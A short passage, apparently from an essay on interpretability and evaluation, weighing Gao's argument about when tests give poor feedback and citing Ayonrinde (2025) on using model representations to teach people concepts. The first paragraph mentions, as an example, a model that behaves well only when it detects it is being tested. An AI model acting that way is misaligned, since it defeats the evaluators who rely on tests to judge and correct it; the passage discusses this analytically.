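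Gao's argument is strongest where tests give poor feedback, such as when a model behaves well only if it detects a test. It is weaker for something like the dose alarm, because the hospital soon finds out whether the alarm works.

Scientific understanding requires variables that people can learn. Ayonrinde (2025), in *Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem*, proposes using a model's own representations to teach people new concepts, either before they read an explanation or as part of it. Until someone has learned the concept behind a variable with a known effect, the work on it is unfinished, though the variable can help researchers decide what to test next, as the payload of the third lookback did in the belief-tracking study.
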